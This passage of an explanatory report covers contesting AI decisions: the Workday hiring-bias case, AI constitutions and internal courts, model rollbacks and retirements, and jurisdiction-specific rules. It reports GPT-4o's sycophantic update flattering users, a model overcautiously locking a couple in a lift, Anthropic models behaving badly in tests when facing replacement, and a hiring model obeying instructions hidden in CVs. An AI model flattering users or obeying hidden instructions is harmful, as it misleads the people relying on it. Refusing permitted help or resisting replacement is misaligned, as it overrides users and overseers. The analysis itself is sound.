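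The federal age discrimination law lets people join such a claim as a "collective" if their situations are similar enough. A court decides this twice, first under a lenient standard so that possible members can hear about the case, and again after reviewing the evidence. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) gave the first approval on May 16. Judge Lin reasoned that the applicants had allegedly faced one unified policy, the use of Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen them. She found that whether the system disadvantages people over 40 has the same answer for all of them, even if employers give its recommendations different weight. Workday objected that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that widespread discrimination, if it had occurred, was no reason to keep people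 from hearing about the case.

More than 15,000 people have since joined. In September 2026, the plaintiffs also asked the court to certify classes for race, sex, age and disability discrimination, which would cover people who have never signed up. *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs argued the cost and complexity of the case made individual lawsuits unrealistic. According to lawyers on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the plaintiffs' theory is that Workday used the same screening architecture for all its customers.

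### Workday's answer

Workday denies the claims and says its customers "maintain full control of their hiring process", according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings from November 10, 2026, in which Workday opposed the classes and asked Lin to break up the age collective. Workday says that two companies built the three features in dispute and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. It also says that for most of the 15,000, there is no evidence that any of these features scored them.

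It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday and others provided contained no ages, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. It also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

That last comparison proves little either way, although it sounds damaging. Most job applications fail, so someone who has applied for hundreds of jobs will have many rejections from both kinds of employer. To find out whether the features made a difference, someone would need to compare success rates for similar applicants and jobs with the features on and off.

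The argument about variation is stronger. In the pymetrics study, applicants' results were connected even though most employers used different models, which suggests that customising a tool does not necessarily make each employer a separate case. But the disparities varied by position, which supports Workday's point.

Updates make the problem worse. The proposed age-discrimination collective goes back to September 2020, and a vendor may replace its models several times in six years. If only one version was biased, applicants scored by other versions have no complaint about that bias. A court could divide the group by version, but only if the vendor kept records of which version scored each applicant.

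HR Dive reports that Workday also argues that the federal age discrimination law does not allow job applicants to bring disparate-impact claims, as two federal appeals courts have held.

Lin has not ruled on the November filings and will hear both on March 9, 2027. If she breaks up the collective, Workday wants her to dismiss the members' claims but leave them free to sue individually, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). Few are likely to sue. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

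### Choosing a route

| Route | Who can start it | What they need to show | How long it takes | What it can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective lawsuit | People the rule has harmed, with lawyers who can carry the cost | A pattern across the group, and claims similar enough to decide together | Years: Mobley sued in 2023, and the hearing on classes is in 2027 | Compensation, and an order to change the practice |
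| Judicial review of a public body | A person affected or, in some countries, a campaign group | That the rule is unlawful | Months once the case starts, as in Robodebt | A declaration that the rule is unlawful, or an order to decide again |
| Complaint to a regulator | Often anyone, including an organisation | Enough to justify an investigation | As long as the regulator chooses | Fines, or an order to change or stop, depending on the law |
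| Organised pressure | Anyone | A pattern that many people recognise | Four days for the exam grades, but it may never work | Only what the organisation agrees to |

In judicial review, a court checks whether a public body acted lawfully. This works well against a written rule, because the challenger can often win by comparing the rule with the statute. But the time limits are short, normally three months in England, so the deadline for challenging an agency's unannounced update could pass before anyone notices it.

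People can bring collective lawsuits against private companies, but Cohen and Suzor list several obstacles. The claim has to fit an existing law and a concrete injury, so a new kind of harm may not qualify. If each person's loss is small, lawyers have little reason to take the case, and if each loss needs separate proof, people may be unable to sue as a group. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court stopped a data protection claim on behalf of more than four million iPhone users partly because each loss needed separate proof. A company may also write terms of service that make class actions harder.

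A regulator can demand records that no applicant could get, and filing a complaint costs almost nothing. But the regulator may not act on it, as New York City's weak enforcement of its hiring law shows. A regulator's priorities can also change with the government. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported Mobley early in his case, citing guidance on AI that it later deleted. President Trump has since ordered federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact. Private plaintiffs can still use the theory, so more of the enforcement now falls to them.

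Public pressure works quickly when the harm is visible and falls on many people at once. The exam students all got their results on the same morning and could compare them. Rejected job applicants don't know one another, and many don't know that software scored them. CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools* gives this lack of awareness as one reason lawsuits over such software are rare. Platforms also respond most to groups that bring in revenue, according to research cited by Cohen and Suzor, who note that Reddit removed volunteer moderators who had shut down their forums to protest a pricing change.

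The routes work best together. A complaint or a leak can produce the records, the records can support a lawsuit, and publicity can bring in people who didn't know they had a claim.

### When no law covers the change

Many changes to a model's general behaviour break no law, which leaves no grounds for a lawsuit. A company usually doesn't have to consult anyone before making its model refuse more medical questions, though a public agency might have to. Users who dislike a change, such as those who campaigned to keep GPT-4o, depend mainly on the company wanting to keep them as customers.

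Some providers publish documents, often called constitutions, about how their models should behave. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a document shapes a model. The model answers a difficult request, a copy of it criticises the answer using a randomly chosen principle, and the model revises its answer. The developer then trains the model on many revised answers. In a second stage, a model judges which of two answers better fits a principle, and further training rewards answers like the one chosen. Thousands of automated judgements thus shape the meaning of a vague word such as "harm", and nobody outside the company can appeal them.

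To show how much depends on interpretation, He and colleagues asked GPT-4 to operate a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm. When a couple wanted to go to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus, the model shut the doors and kept them inside. That is a possible reading of the rule, though few people would choose it. In law, a higher court could correct such a reading and its ruling would guide later cases, but AI training has no equivalent process.

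He and colleagues tried two partial remedies, rewriting ambiguous rules and telling the model how to interpret them. Both made a panel of interpreters agree more often across 5,000 scenarios drawn from real conversations. Agreement makes a model more predictable, but the interpreters could agree on a bad reading, such as locking the couple in.

### A court inside the company

Darmon and Reed (2026), in *Courts for AI Constitutions*, propose that AI companies set up internal courts to settle such questions. Any user could flag an answer by clicking a button and adding a short explanation. Software would pick out the flags that raise an open question affecting many users, and perhaps five to seven full-time staff would choose which to hear. Outsiders could submit arguments. The court would publish its reasons. The company would use the court's opinions to train the next model and perhaps let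 current models consult them directly.

Suppose a model refuses to tell a nurse which dose of a drug is dangerous, because the same information could help someone harm themselves. She and hundreds of other nurses flag the refusal. The court could decide what evidence of a professional purpose is enough, and its reasoning would then also apply to pharmacists and vets. The proposal works well here because the person complaining is a user, the constitution is unclear, and the answer is useful to others.

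The rejected job applicant would get much less from it. She never used the model, so she can't submit a complaint through it. The constitution probably doesn't say how much weight to give foreign experience, and the software firm, which does use the model, sees only a number. To help her, an internal court would have to accept complaints from people affected by a model's output and from groups acting for them. The suggested minimum number of users with the same complaint would also exclude harms that affect only a few people.

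Each ruling would also be an update to the model, so training it on an opinion about drug doses could worsen some of its answers on other subjects. If current models consulted the opinions directly, a ruling could change their behaviour for every customer on the day the court issued it. Darmon and Reed expect the models to become more predictable for customers over time, but accept that behaviour may vary more in the short term. Each ruling would therefore need the same testing and notice as any other material change.

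### Delay and capture

The closest precedent is Meta's Oversight Board, and Darmon and Reed think it largely failed. It issued fewer than 250 decisions in five years, while Meta made hundreds of billions of decisions about posts. Each ruling applied only to nearly identical posts, the board's members worked part-time, and Meta could ignore its broader recommendations.

Darmon and Reed argue that an AI court could have far more effect with just as few cases, because a model can learn a principle from a small number of well-reasoned examples and apply it elsewhere. But a model would also generalise from a badly reasoned opinion. A court of seven people would take weeks or months to decide a case, while an update can reach all users in an hour. For urgent harms, the court would need the power to suspend a change and rule on it later.

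They would put the court inside the company because its members need technical knowledge and because only the company can change the model. This avoids the Oversight Board's weakness, but it means the judges work for one of the parties. Cohen and Suzor give several examples of how insecure such bodies can be. Google dissolved its AI ethics board after a dispute over its members, and Twitter's safety council ended when the company changed hands. OpenAI's board used its formal power to dismiss the chief executive in 2023 but gave no clear reasons, and pressure from staff and investors soon brought him back.

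Cohen and Suzor argue that to contest how companies run AI, people need the ability to organise, a division of power among several bodies, and information from independent sources. They favour many partly independent bodies that check one another over one strong court. Their suggestions include internal reviewers whom the company can't easily dismiss, rules against conflicts of interest, and permission for members to publish dissenting opinions.

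They also consider options outside the company. A government that buys an AI system could write public commitments into the contract, and the law could let public interest groups enforce them. This could protect people in the applicant's position, but it depends on a buyer large enough to get the terms it wants, and it covers only the systems that buyer uses.

### Writing the disagreement down

A court gives one answer to each question, even where people will go on disagreeing. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose in *Living constitutions* that a constitution mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. A settled provision is one that people generally agree on. A contested provision has a main text and at least one minority text, with a record of who supported each and why. An underdetermined provision leaves the matter open until somebody knows where and how the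 model will operate.

To keep contested provisions rare, a provision should count as contested only if the disagreement about it persists after informed discussion, is shared by a group rather than scattered individuals, and concerns values rather than facts. A provision on how a model should discuss assisted dying might qualify, but one on whether foreign experience predicts success in a job would not, since evidence could settle the question. When a provision is contested, the model could present both views, follow the main text unless a customer chooses the minority view, or refer the matter to a person.

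The record would help people who lose an argument show at the next review that they had raised the problem before. A group that lost every time could point to a pattern. If an update changed the model's behaviour on a contested question, those who lost could also check whether the text had changed or only the training.

Beltoft and colleagues tested the procedure in a computer simulation with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 25 model developers and 25 randomly chosen citizens. When bad-faith citizens tried to get harmful provisions adopted, the process held up reliably until they made up more than 55% of the population. When they instead flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement, it held up until they exceeded 80%, but these claims crowded out many genuine proposals.

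These results assume that all the developers act in good faith. With 75% developer seats, the simulated committee resisted even a population made up entirely of bad actors, but that doesn't protect someone whose complaint is about the developer. In the simulation, an honest member backs a harmful provision 15% of the time and a bad one 95% of the time, and a provision needs 25 votes to pass. At those rates, if developers held half the seats and all 25 acted in bad faith while every citizen was honest, a harmful provision would get 27.5 votes on average and pass about nine times in ten, so a provider with half the seats can capture the process without outside help.

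The committee also fell behind even when there were no bad actors. It could handle 20 items per round, and citizens made 20 new proposals per round, not counting disputes over existing provisions. After 100 rounds, 465 items were waiting, more than 23 rounds of work. A larger budget could fix this, but a provider that doesn't like the complaints could keep the budget small.

Beltoft and colleagues designed their proposal for models that a country builds for its own people, using Denmark as the example. They argue that such a project has a democratic mandate that a commercial model lacks. A private provider could copy the three labels, but it would have no obligation to accept the committee's decisions.

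### A provider's right to design its product

A provider can object that the model is its product and that customers who dislike it can buy another. Outside control could make every model cautious and alike, whereas competition lets one company offer a blunt model and another a gentle one. In the US, a provider could also argue that its model's answers are protected speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about which posts to show as expression that the Constitution can protect.

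Darmon and Reed reply that companies have governed people before, in colonies and company towns, and that the law gradually made them respect some of the rights that bind governments. The US Supreme Court, for example, required company towns to allow free speech on their streets. The comparison has limits, because a person who uses a chatbot for recipes can change provider in minutes, while residents of a company town had no other streets to use.

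How far the objection applies should therefore depend on who is affected. Cohen and Suzor likewise hold that a model that evaluates people should be contestable in different ways from one that writes text. A provider has a good claim to decide how warm or talkative its assistant is, as long as users have an alternative and some warning, but a much weaker claim to decide, without answering to anyone, how a model ranks job applicants. This is because applicants didn't choose the product, and the other employers they apply to may be using the same one.

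## Rolling back an update and repairing what it did

A company that accepts a complaint about its model has to withdraw the faulty version, and somebody has to correct what that version did while it was in use. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and encouraged some of them in harmful ideas. OpenAI then published a detailed account of how the update had passed its checks.

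### How the April 2025 update got through

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a pattern in which a model pursues human approval above everything else. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Each of the update's changes had looked like an improvement on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy back.

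The combined update then went through four kinds of check.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good, but with no specific test for flattery |
| Expert testing | Conversations with staff who know the intended behaviour | Some testers felt that the model was "slightly off" |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus subjects such as suicide | Nothing that stopped the release |
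| Small user test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the new version |

OpenAI had to choose between its testers' impressions and its numbers. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user test was little help because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. Training had pushed the model towards answers that people rate highly, and the test then showed that people liked its answers. Someone who gets an enthusiastic reply about a bad business plan may press thumbs-up long before the plan fails. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A vendor would repeat the mistake if it tested a hiring tool by asking recruiters whether they liked the shortlists, since recruiters don't see the good applicants the tool left out.

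OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it on Friday. Its *Model Release Notes* mentioned only "subtle changes to the way it responds", which were supposed to make conversations more productive. Staff watched early reactions for two days and concluded by Sunday that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday, April 28, they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. According to MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025), free users had the earlier version back by Tuesday, while paying users were still waiting.

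OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, to let behaviour problems block a release even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement, and to announce subtle changes. It can't keep the last promise for changes it doesn't know it has made. On January 10, 2026, for example, OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 spent thinking in two of its settings and accidentally shortened it in a third, called Extended. It restored Extended on February 4.

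### Withdrawing a model that people want to keep

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT as each account received the new model. There was no transition period, as Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, and old conversations opened in GPT-5. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API. On August 8, after a wave of protest, chief executive Sam Altman announced that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers, and by August 12 all paying users could select it. Altman said in a post, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back online after users melt down*, that OpenAI had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities.

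This was a narrower remedy than the one in April. GPT-5 remained the default, and free users didn't get the old model back.

Altman had also promised "plenty of notice" before any later retirement. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13. This gave users 15 days' notice, while the company states six months for generally available API models. OpenAI (2026) justified the retirement by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that newer models now offered the warmth and control over tone that GPT-4o's supporters had asked for.

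The 0.1% figure is less decisive than it looks. OpenAI doesn't say whether it is a share of all users or only of those who could select the model. Willison put ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million in August 2025, and 0.1% of that is 700,000 people. OpenAI had also made other models the default, so anyone who wanted GPT-4o had to pay and then select it from a menu. The figure also doesn't measure how much each remaining user would lose.

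The evidence from people who wanted to keep the model also has weaknesses. An online petition attracted more than 20,000 signatures, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*, but signing takes little effort. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the August protest. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work. One person who ran a creative business called losing it without notice a huge blow. However, the posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who write under a protest hashtag don't represent everyone who used the model.

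Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, covered a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. Among posts that made a specific demand, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42% wanted access to the model. About 12% asked for a fairer transition, such as more notice or an adequate replacement, and 1% asked for compensation or similar redress. A language model sorted the posts into these categories, and Wu has not yet checked the results against human judgement, so the percentages are provisional. They suggest that many users objected to how OpenAI made the decision as well as to its result.

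There was also a safety argument for retirement. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal, which would make their attachment a safety concern. This may be true of some users, but it can't be a general answer to the protests, because every objection would then count as evidence for the company's decision. It also doesn't apply to people who missed using the model for work.

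The academic Casey Fiesler pointed out in August 2025 that losing a model overnight may also harm someone who depends on it for emotional support. The safety concerns are therefore a better argument for retiring the model gradually, with help for those who depend on it, than for retiring it suddenly. OpenAI did not give these concerns as a reason in its January announcement.

### Carrying out a rollback

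A provider can roll back an update for everyone, and a deployer can roll it back for its own product if it still has access to the earlier version. Both need to prepare before anything goes wrong.

1. Keep the earlier version ready to run, together with the instructions, filters, settings and cut-offs that went with it.
2. Write down which measurements will trigger a rollback, and how far they have to move.
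3. Name a person, and a deputy, who can order a rollback at any hour without first proving what caused the problem.
4. Check that the surrounding software still works with the earlier version.
5. After the switch, confirm that the earlier version is answering everyone, and compare its results on a fixed set of cases with those from before the update.

An earlier version counts as ready for a rollback only if someone has recently sent it a request and received an answer. Documentation is not enough, because it can contradict itself. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* first states that GPT-4o is no longer available in ChatGPT, but later lists it among the older models that an administrator can turn on.

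How long a fault lasts depends largely on what triggers the rollback. The table shows how several companies discovered problems and how long the changes were in effect.

| Change | In effect | How the problem came to light |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | 4 to 5 days | User feedback and internal monitoring |
| OpenAI's o4-mini update, June 2025 | Less than a week | Automated monitoring found that more content was being flagged |
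| GPT-5.2's Extended setting, January 2026 | 25 days | Not stated |
| Claude Code's lower default effort, March 2026 | 34 days | User complaints |
| Claude Code's word limit, April 2026 | 4 days | Broader tests during an investigation |
| Instagram's AI image feature, July 2026 | Less than a week | Public criticism |

The Instagram feature let people generate images inspired by other users' public accounts. Meta withdrew it after privacy objections, according to Gulf News' *Meta removes controversial Instagram AI feature after user backlash*. *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) describes other quick withdrawals that summer. Complaints work well when people can photograph and share a fault. They worked much more slowly for Claude Code, where three separate problems affected different users at different times. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude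 Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that the combined effect felt like a vague decline and was hard to distinguish from normal variation.

OpenAI's monitoring of o4-mini is a better example for hiring, because it didn't depend on complaints. An employer could set a similar alarm on the daily share of applicants who reach the shortlist. If the share normally stays between 27% and 33%, two days in a row at 22% could trigger a rollback while somebody looks for the cause.

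The people who notice a problem often lack the authority to act on it. In April 2025, OpenAI's expert testers could raise doubts but couldn't stop the release. The person on duty needs permission to roll back an update even if doing so may turn out to be a mistake, because an unnecessary rollback usually means going a few days without a slightly better model, while a late one leaves the faulty model deciding cases.

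Restoring an old model can cause new faults if the surrounding software is still adjusted for the new one. Suppose a vendor finds that a new model scores all CVs about five points lower, so it moves the cut-off from 70 to 65. If it later restores the old model but leaves the cut-off at 65, the tool will shortlist too many people. Temporary patches also need checking, because a system prompt that tells a flattering model to be more critical could make the earlier version unpleasantly harsh.

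The technical work can also take much longer than a day. According to Tweakers' *Microsoft rolt Bing Image Creator terug naar eerdere versie na klachten*, Microsoft was returning Bing Image Creator to an earlier version of the image model DALL-E 3 after complaints about quality. The process had already taken more than a week, and Microsoft's head of search expected it to take another two to three weeks.

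Deployers can prepare by making models easy to replace. The software company GitLab connects its AI features to models through a shared layer of code, so it can usually redirect requests without releasing a new version of its product. GitLab's *AI Continuity Plan* covers a supplier that changes its terms on customer data, but most of the steps would also suit a bad update. GitLab considers switching the feature off, tests a replacement for the task on a small scale, and then redirects traffic to it. The plan also names the teams responsible and requires up-to-date contact details.

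One weakness for customers is that GitLab updates its documentation but doesn't notify them if the replacement comes from an existing supplier and nothing else important changes. A deployer that switches to escape an unannounced update may therefore impose one on its own customers.

Releasing updates gradually reduces the need for large rollbacks. After its problems in 2026, Anthropic promised to release changes gradually, with "soak periods" in which a change runs for a while before it spreads further. If a new version assesses only 5% of applicants in its first four days, a fault affects 80 people out of 1,600 instead of all of them. However, two applicants for the same job may face different rules on the same day, so an employer should finish each vacancy on the version it started with.

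### When to repair the new version instead

Engineers call it fixing forward when they correct a faulty new version and keep it in service. This is better than a rollback if the old version has a serious flaw that the update removed. Suppose an old hiring model obeyed instructions that applicants hid in white text in their CVs, such as "award full marks", and the update stopped this. Restoring the old model would help applicants with foreign experience, but it would also let anyone who knew the trick reach the shortlist.

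Fixing forward also makes sense when engineers know the cause and can correct it without affecting anything else. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code to delete old reasoning one time, when a user returned to a session after an hour's break. A coding error made it delete the reasoning at every later turn too, so the model kept losing its reasons for earlier choices. Anthropic corrected the error on April 10. A fault in a model's weights is harder to repair this way, because further training may create new faults and must itself be tested.

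A provider can sometimes combine the two approaches by restoring the old model with a new safeguard, as Anthropic did when it ended its suspension of Fable 5. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-4o after August 2025. By late September, ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. This addressed a known weakness of the old model without withdrawing it, but some users felt they had got GPT-4o back in name only. About 21% of the posts with specific demands in Wu's collection opposed such interventions.

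If both versions are dangerous, the deployer should switch the tool off and have people make the decisions until one version is safe. A provider that refuses a rollback on security grounds should have to describe the flaw in confidence to a regulator or an outside expert. Otherwise, providers could refuse any rollback by claiming that the old version was unsafe.

### What a rollback leaves in place

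Restoring a model affects only its future answers. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder during the April 2025 episode and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which it supplied. Someone who really had an eating disorder might have acted on them before the rollback.

Models that act on a user's behalf can leave more to repair, such as sent emails, deleted files and purchases. Undoing these actions requires a log of every action and a separate step for each, such as a refund or a restored backup, and some can't be undone. In September 2025, OpenAI updated its published rules for model behaviour to say that a model should prefer reversible actions, and minimise and disclose irreversible ones. That would make later repairs easier if the faulty version still follows the rule.

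People also adapt to whichever version they have, including a faulty one if it stays in use long enough. Users in Lai's study had spent months learning how GPT-4o behaved and building their work around it. A rollback after four days returns people to something familiar, but after a year many of them will never have used the old version, so restoring it is effectively another update that needs its own tests and notice.

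A provider cannot recall open weights once people have downloaded them. If the model is faulty, the provider can release a corrected one and ask people to switch, but they can keep running the faulty one for as long as they like. This also helps deployers, who can keep a copy of a good version and return to it without asking anyone.

An earlier version can also become unavailable. In March 2025, OpenAI made the latest GPT-4o from ChatGPT available to developers under the alias chatgpt-4o-latest and said it planned to bring the improvements to a model with a fixed, dated name. It removed the alias on February 17, 2026. According to Wu, the newest dated GPT-4o was still the one from November 2024, so neither developers nor users could call the later version. OpenAI may still have the weights, but an outsider could not re-run a decision made by that version.

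### Keeping the weights of retired models

Some of that loss is avoidable, because storing a model costs far less than serving it. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of every model it uses heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It did so partly for researchers and for users who value a particular model. Anthropic also hopes that preservation will make retirement less threatening to its models, some of which had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement. More speculatively, it thinks that models might have interests of their own. In November 2025, the blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies.

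The promise doesn't give anyone access. Anthropic says it still has to retire old models because the cost and complexity of serving models rise roughly in line with their number. It has made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on January 5, 2026. Paying users can still select the model, and developers can apply to use it. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic says it isn't committing to do the same for every model.

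Someone contesting an old decision would need only occasional access to the retired model. A provider could load it for a few days each quarter and let courts, regulators and deployers with open appeals run their cases. This would cost much less than keeping the model in service all year. The weights alone may not reproduce the result, so the provider would also need to keep the old system prompt, filters and settings, which Anthropic's promise about weights doesn't cover.

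*On model weight preservation* objects to making such a promise unconditional. If a model turned out to be able to help someone build biological weapons, its developer might need to destroy the weights, since someone could steal them or the model could copy them elsewhere. This justifies an exception in extreme cases, but not deleting an ordinary model that ranked job applicants. Before destroying a model, a provider should give deployers time to finish any reviews that depend on it, unless the delay would be dangerous.

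### Reopening the cases from a faulty period

Reopening means deciding cases again after a faulty version has decided them. It needs to be a separate duty because the provider can roll back a model without knowing that any of these cases exist, and the deployer may not know about the rollback. A provider's notice should therefore give the exact times the faulty version started and stopped answering, the model names and customer groups affected, and the kind of error.

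Suppose the software firm in the hiring example had been able to return to the old model, and did so after four days. The employer had scored 400 CVs a day, so it has 1,600 cases to consider. The employer could proceed as follows.

1. Suspend the routine deletion of records, hold back any rejections that it hasn't sent, and keep unfilled vacancies open.
2. Find the affected cases by the model version in each saved response. If the records don't show the version, include every case from the start of the release to the end of the rollback, because both can take a day or more.
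3. Run each CV through the restored model three times, with the instructions and cut-off from before the update.
4. Compare the new results with the old ones, and send the cases that may have changed to a recruiter.
5. Tell the people whose result changes what happened, and offer them a remedy.

In this invented example, the comparison produces four groups.

| Result in the faulty period | Score from the restored model | People | What the employer does |
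|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 70 or more in at least one run | 90 | A recruiter reads the CV without seeing any score |
| Rejected | Below 70 in every run | 1,030 | The rejection stands, and the person can still appeal |
| Shortlisted | 70 or more in at least one run | 440 | Nothing |
| Shortlisted | Below 70 in every run | 40 | They stay on the shortlist |

The applicant who scored 68 is among the 90, because the restored model gives her about 73. Some of the others are on the list only because scores vary a little from run to run, and the restored model can also be wrong, so a person should make the decision. Reading the 90 CVs at ten minutes each takes 15 hours, whereas reading all 1,120 rejected CVs would take about 187.

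Suppose the recruiters would have shortlisted 50 of the 90. The employer can invite those whose vacancy is still open to an interview, and offer the others an interview for the next similar job or some compensation. If the employer had instead waited for appeals, and people had appealed and won at the rates seen in American health insurance, it would have corrected about five of the 50 rejections.

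The 40 people who got onto the shortlist through the error keep their places, since they did nothing wrong and keeping them only means a few extra interviews. In other settings, the favourable results may be the most urgent to correct. If a faulty model had approved dangerous combinations of drugs, the clinic would first need to contact the patients whose prescriptions the model had approved.

If the old model is no longer available, the employer can't produce the second column of the table, but it can still have recruiters read the CVs that fell just short. If 200 people scored between 60 and 69, that would take about 33 hours. The width of this band should depend on how far the update is known to have moved scores, and it should be wider for the groups that the update harmed most.

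A uniform remedy, such as Anthropic's reset of usage limits after the Claude Code problems, is much simpler when everyone has suffered a similar, small loss. It wouldn't help rejected applicants, who lost different opportunities and in most cases weren't harmed by the update.

The time limit for requesting a review should start when the deployer tells the applicant about the fault, because she can't ask for a review of a fault that nobody has told her about. The main argument against reopening decisions is that they have to become final at some point. Employers fill jobs, agencies spend budgets, and someone who has already received a benefit may have planned around it. These are reasons to limit what a deployer takes away from people and how far back it searches, but they don't justify a deadline that runs from the date of the original decision.

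## Applying different rules in different jurisdictions

A rollback usually changes a model for every customer, even if only one country objected to the update. A provider can sometimes avoid this by making the same model behave differently in different places, so that a French rule affects only users in France. This works only if the provider can identify which users the rule covers.

### How one model can follow several sets of rules

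A provider usually infers a user's location from the internet address of the request, sometimes checking it against the account's billing country or phone number. Users can disguise their address with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through a server elsewhere. The address can also differ from the location of the people the model helps to judge. If the software firm in the hiring example runs its tool on a server in Virginia, Google receives a request from an American address, even if the applicant and the job are both in Dublin. Only the firm and the employer know that Irish law applies, so one of them has to apply it.

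The cheapest way for a provider to apply a local rule is to add regional instructions to the system prompt or a regional filter around the model. The provider could tell its model to give the local emergency number, or block images of symbols that are illegal in Germany. Whoever writes the prompt or runs the filter controls the rule and can change it in minutes without telling anyone. Models sometimes fail to follow instructions, and filters block harmless requests along with forbidden ones. An auditor who tests the model from another country may never encounter the rule.

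A provider can also switch off a whole feature, such as image editing, for accounts in one country. Outsiders can check this more easily, because they only need to test whether the feature works. The block fails if the provider leaves the feature available by another route, such as a separate app or the API.

Training a separate version for a country can change behavior that instructions don't reliably affect, such as how the model interprets a regional dialect. The provider normally controls this version too, unless a government has commissioned it. Each version needs its own tests. A provider that updates ten national versions six times a year has 60 releases to compare case by case, and it will be tempted to leave the smallest countries on an old model.

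A country or deployer has the most control when it runs a model's weights locally and can choose which weights to run. An agency that downloads an open-weight model can retrain it or refuse an update. In February 2025, the search company Perplexity released a retrained copy of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that answered political questions the original had avoided. An agency that runs its own model must also find and repair faults itself, and it may lack the staff. Renting a closed model in a national data centre gives much less control, because the provider can still replace or withdraw the model even if the data stays in the country.

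### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, a US order about foreigners made two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, unavailable worldwide. Anthropic had released both on June 9. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, has stronger safeguards against misuse, including hacking. Only vetted organisations could use Mythos 5.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), he ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

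A regional filter couldn't have enforced this order, because it covered people such as a Canadian engineer on a temporary visa in San Francisco, whose requests look the same as those of an American at the next desk. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everyone and left its older models running. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) notes that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

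The shutdown affected people who had no part in the dispute. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was evaluating the models. CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, argues that the order hurt security staff who used the models to defend computer systems.

Deployers had to find every place where their software still called the models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised them to check aliases, routing and fallback settings, and to record which substitute they used and when. It also warned that a substitute might need its own validation. A company that switched to Opus 4.8 that evening had, in effect, installed an update without comparing the two versions.

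### Was using the model an export?

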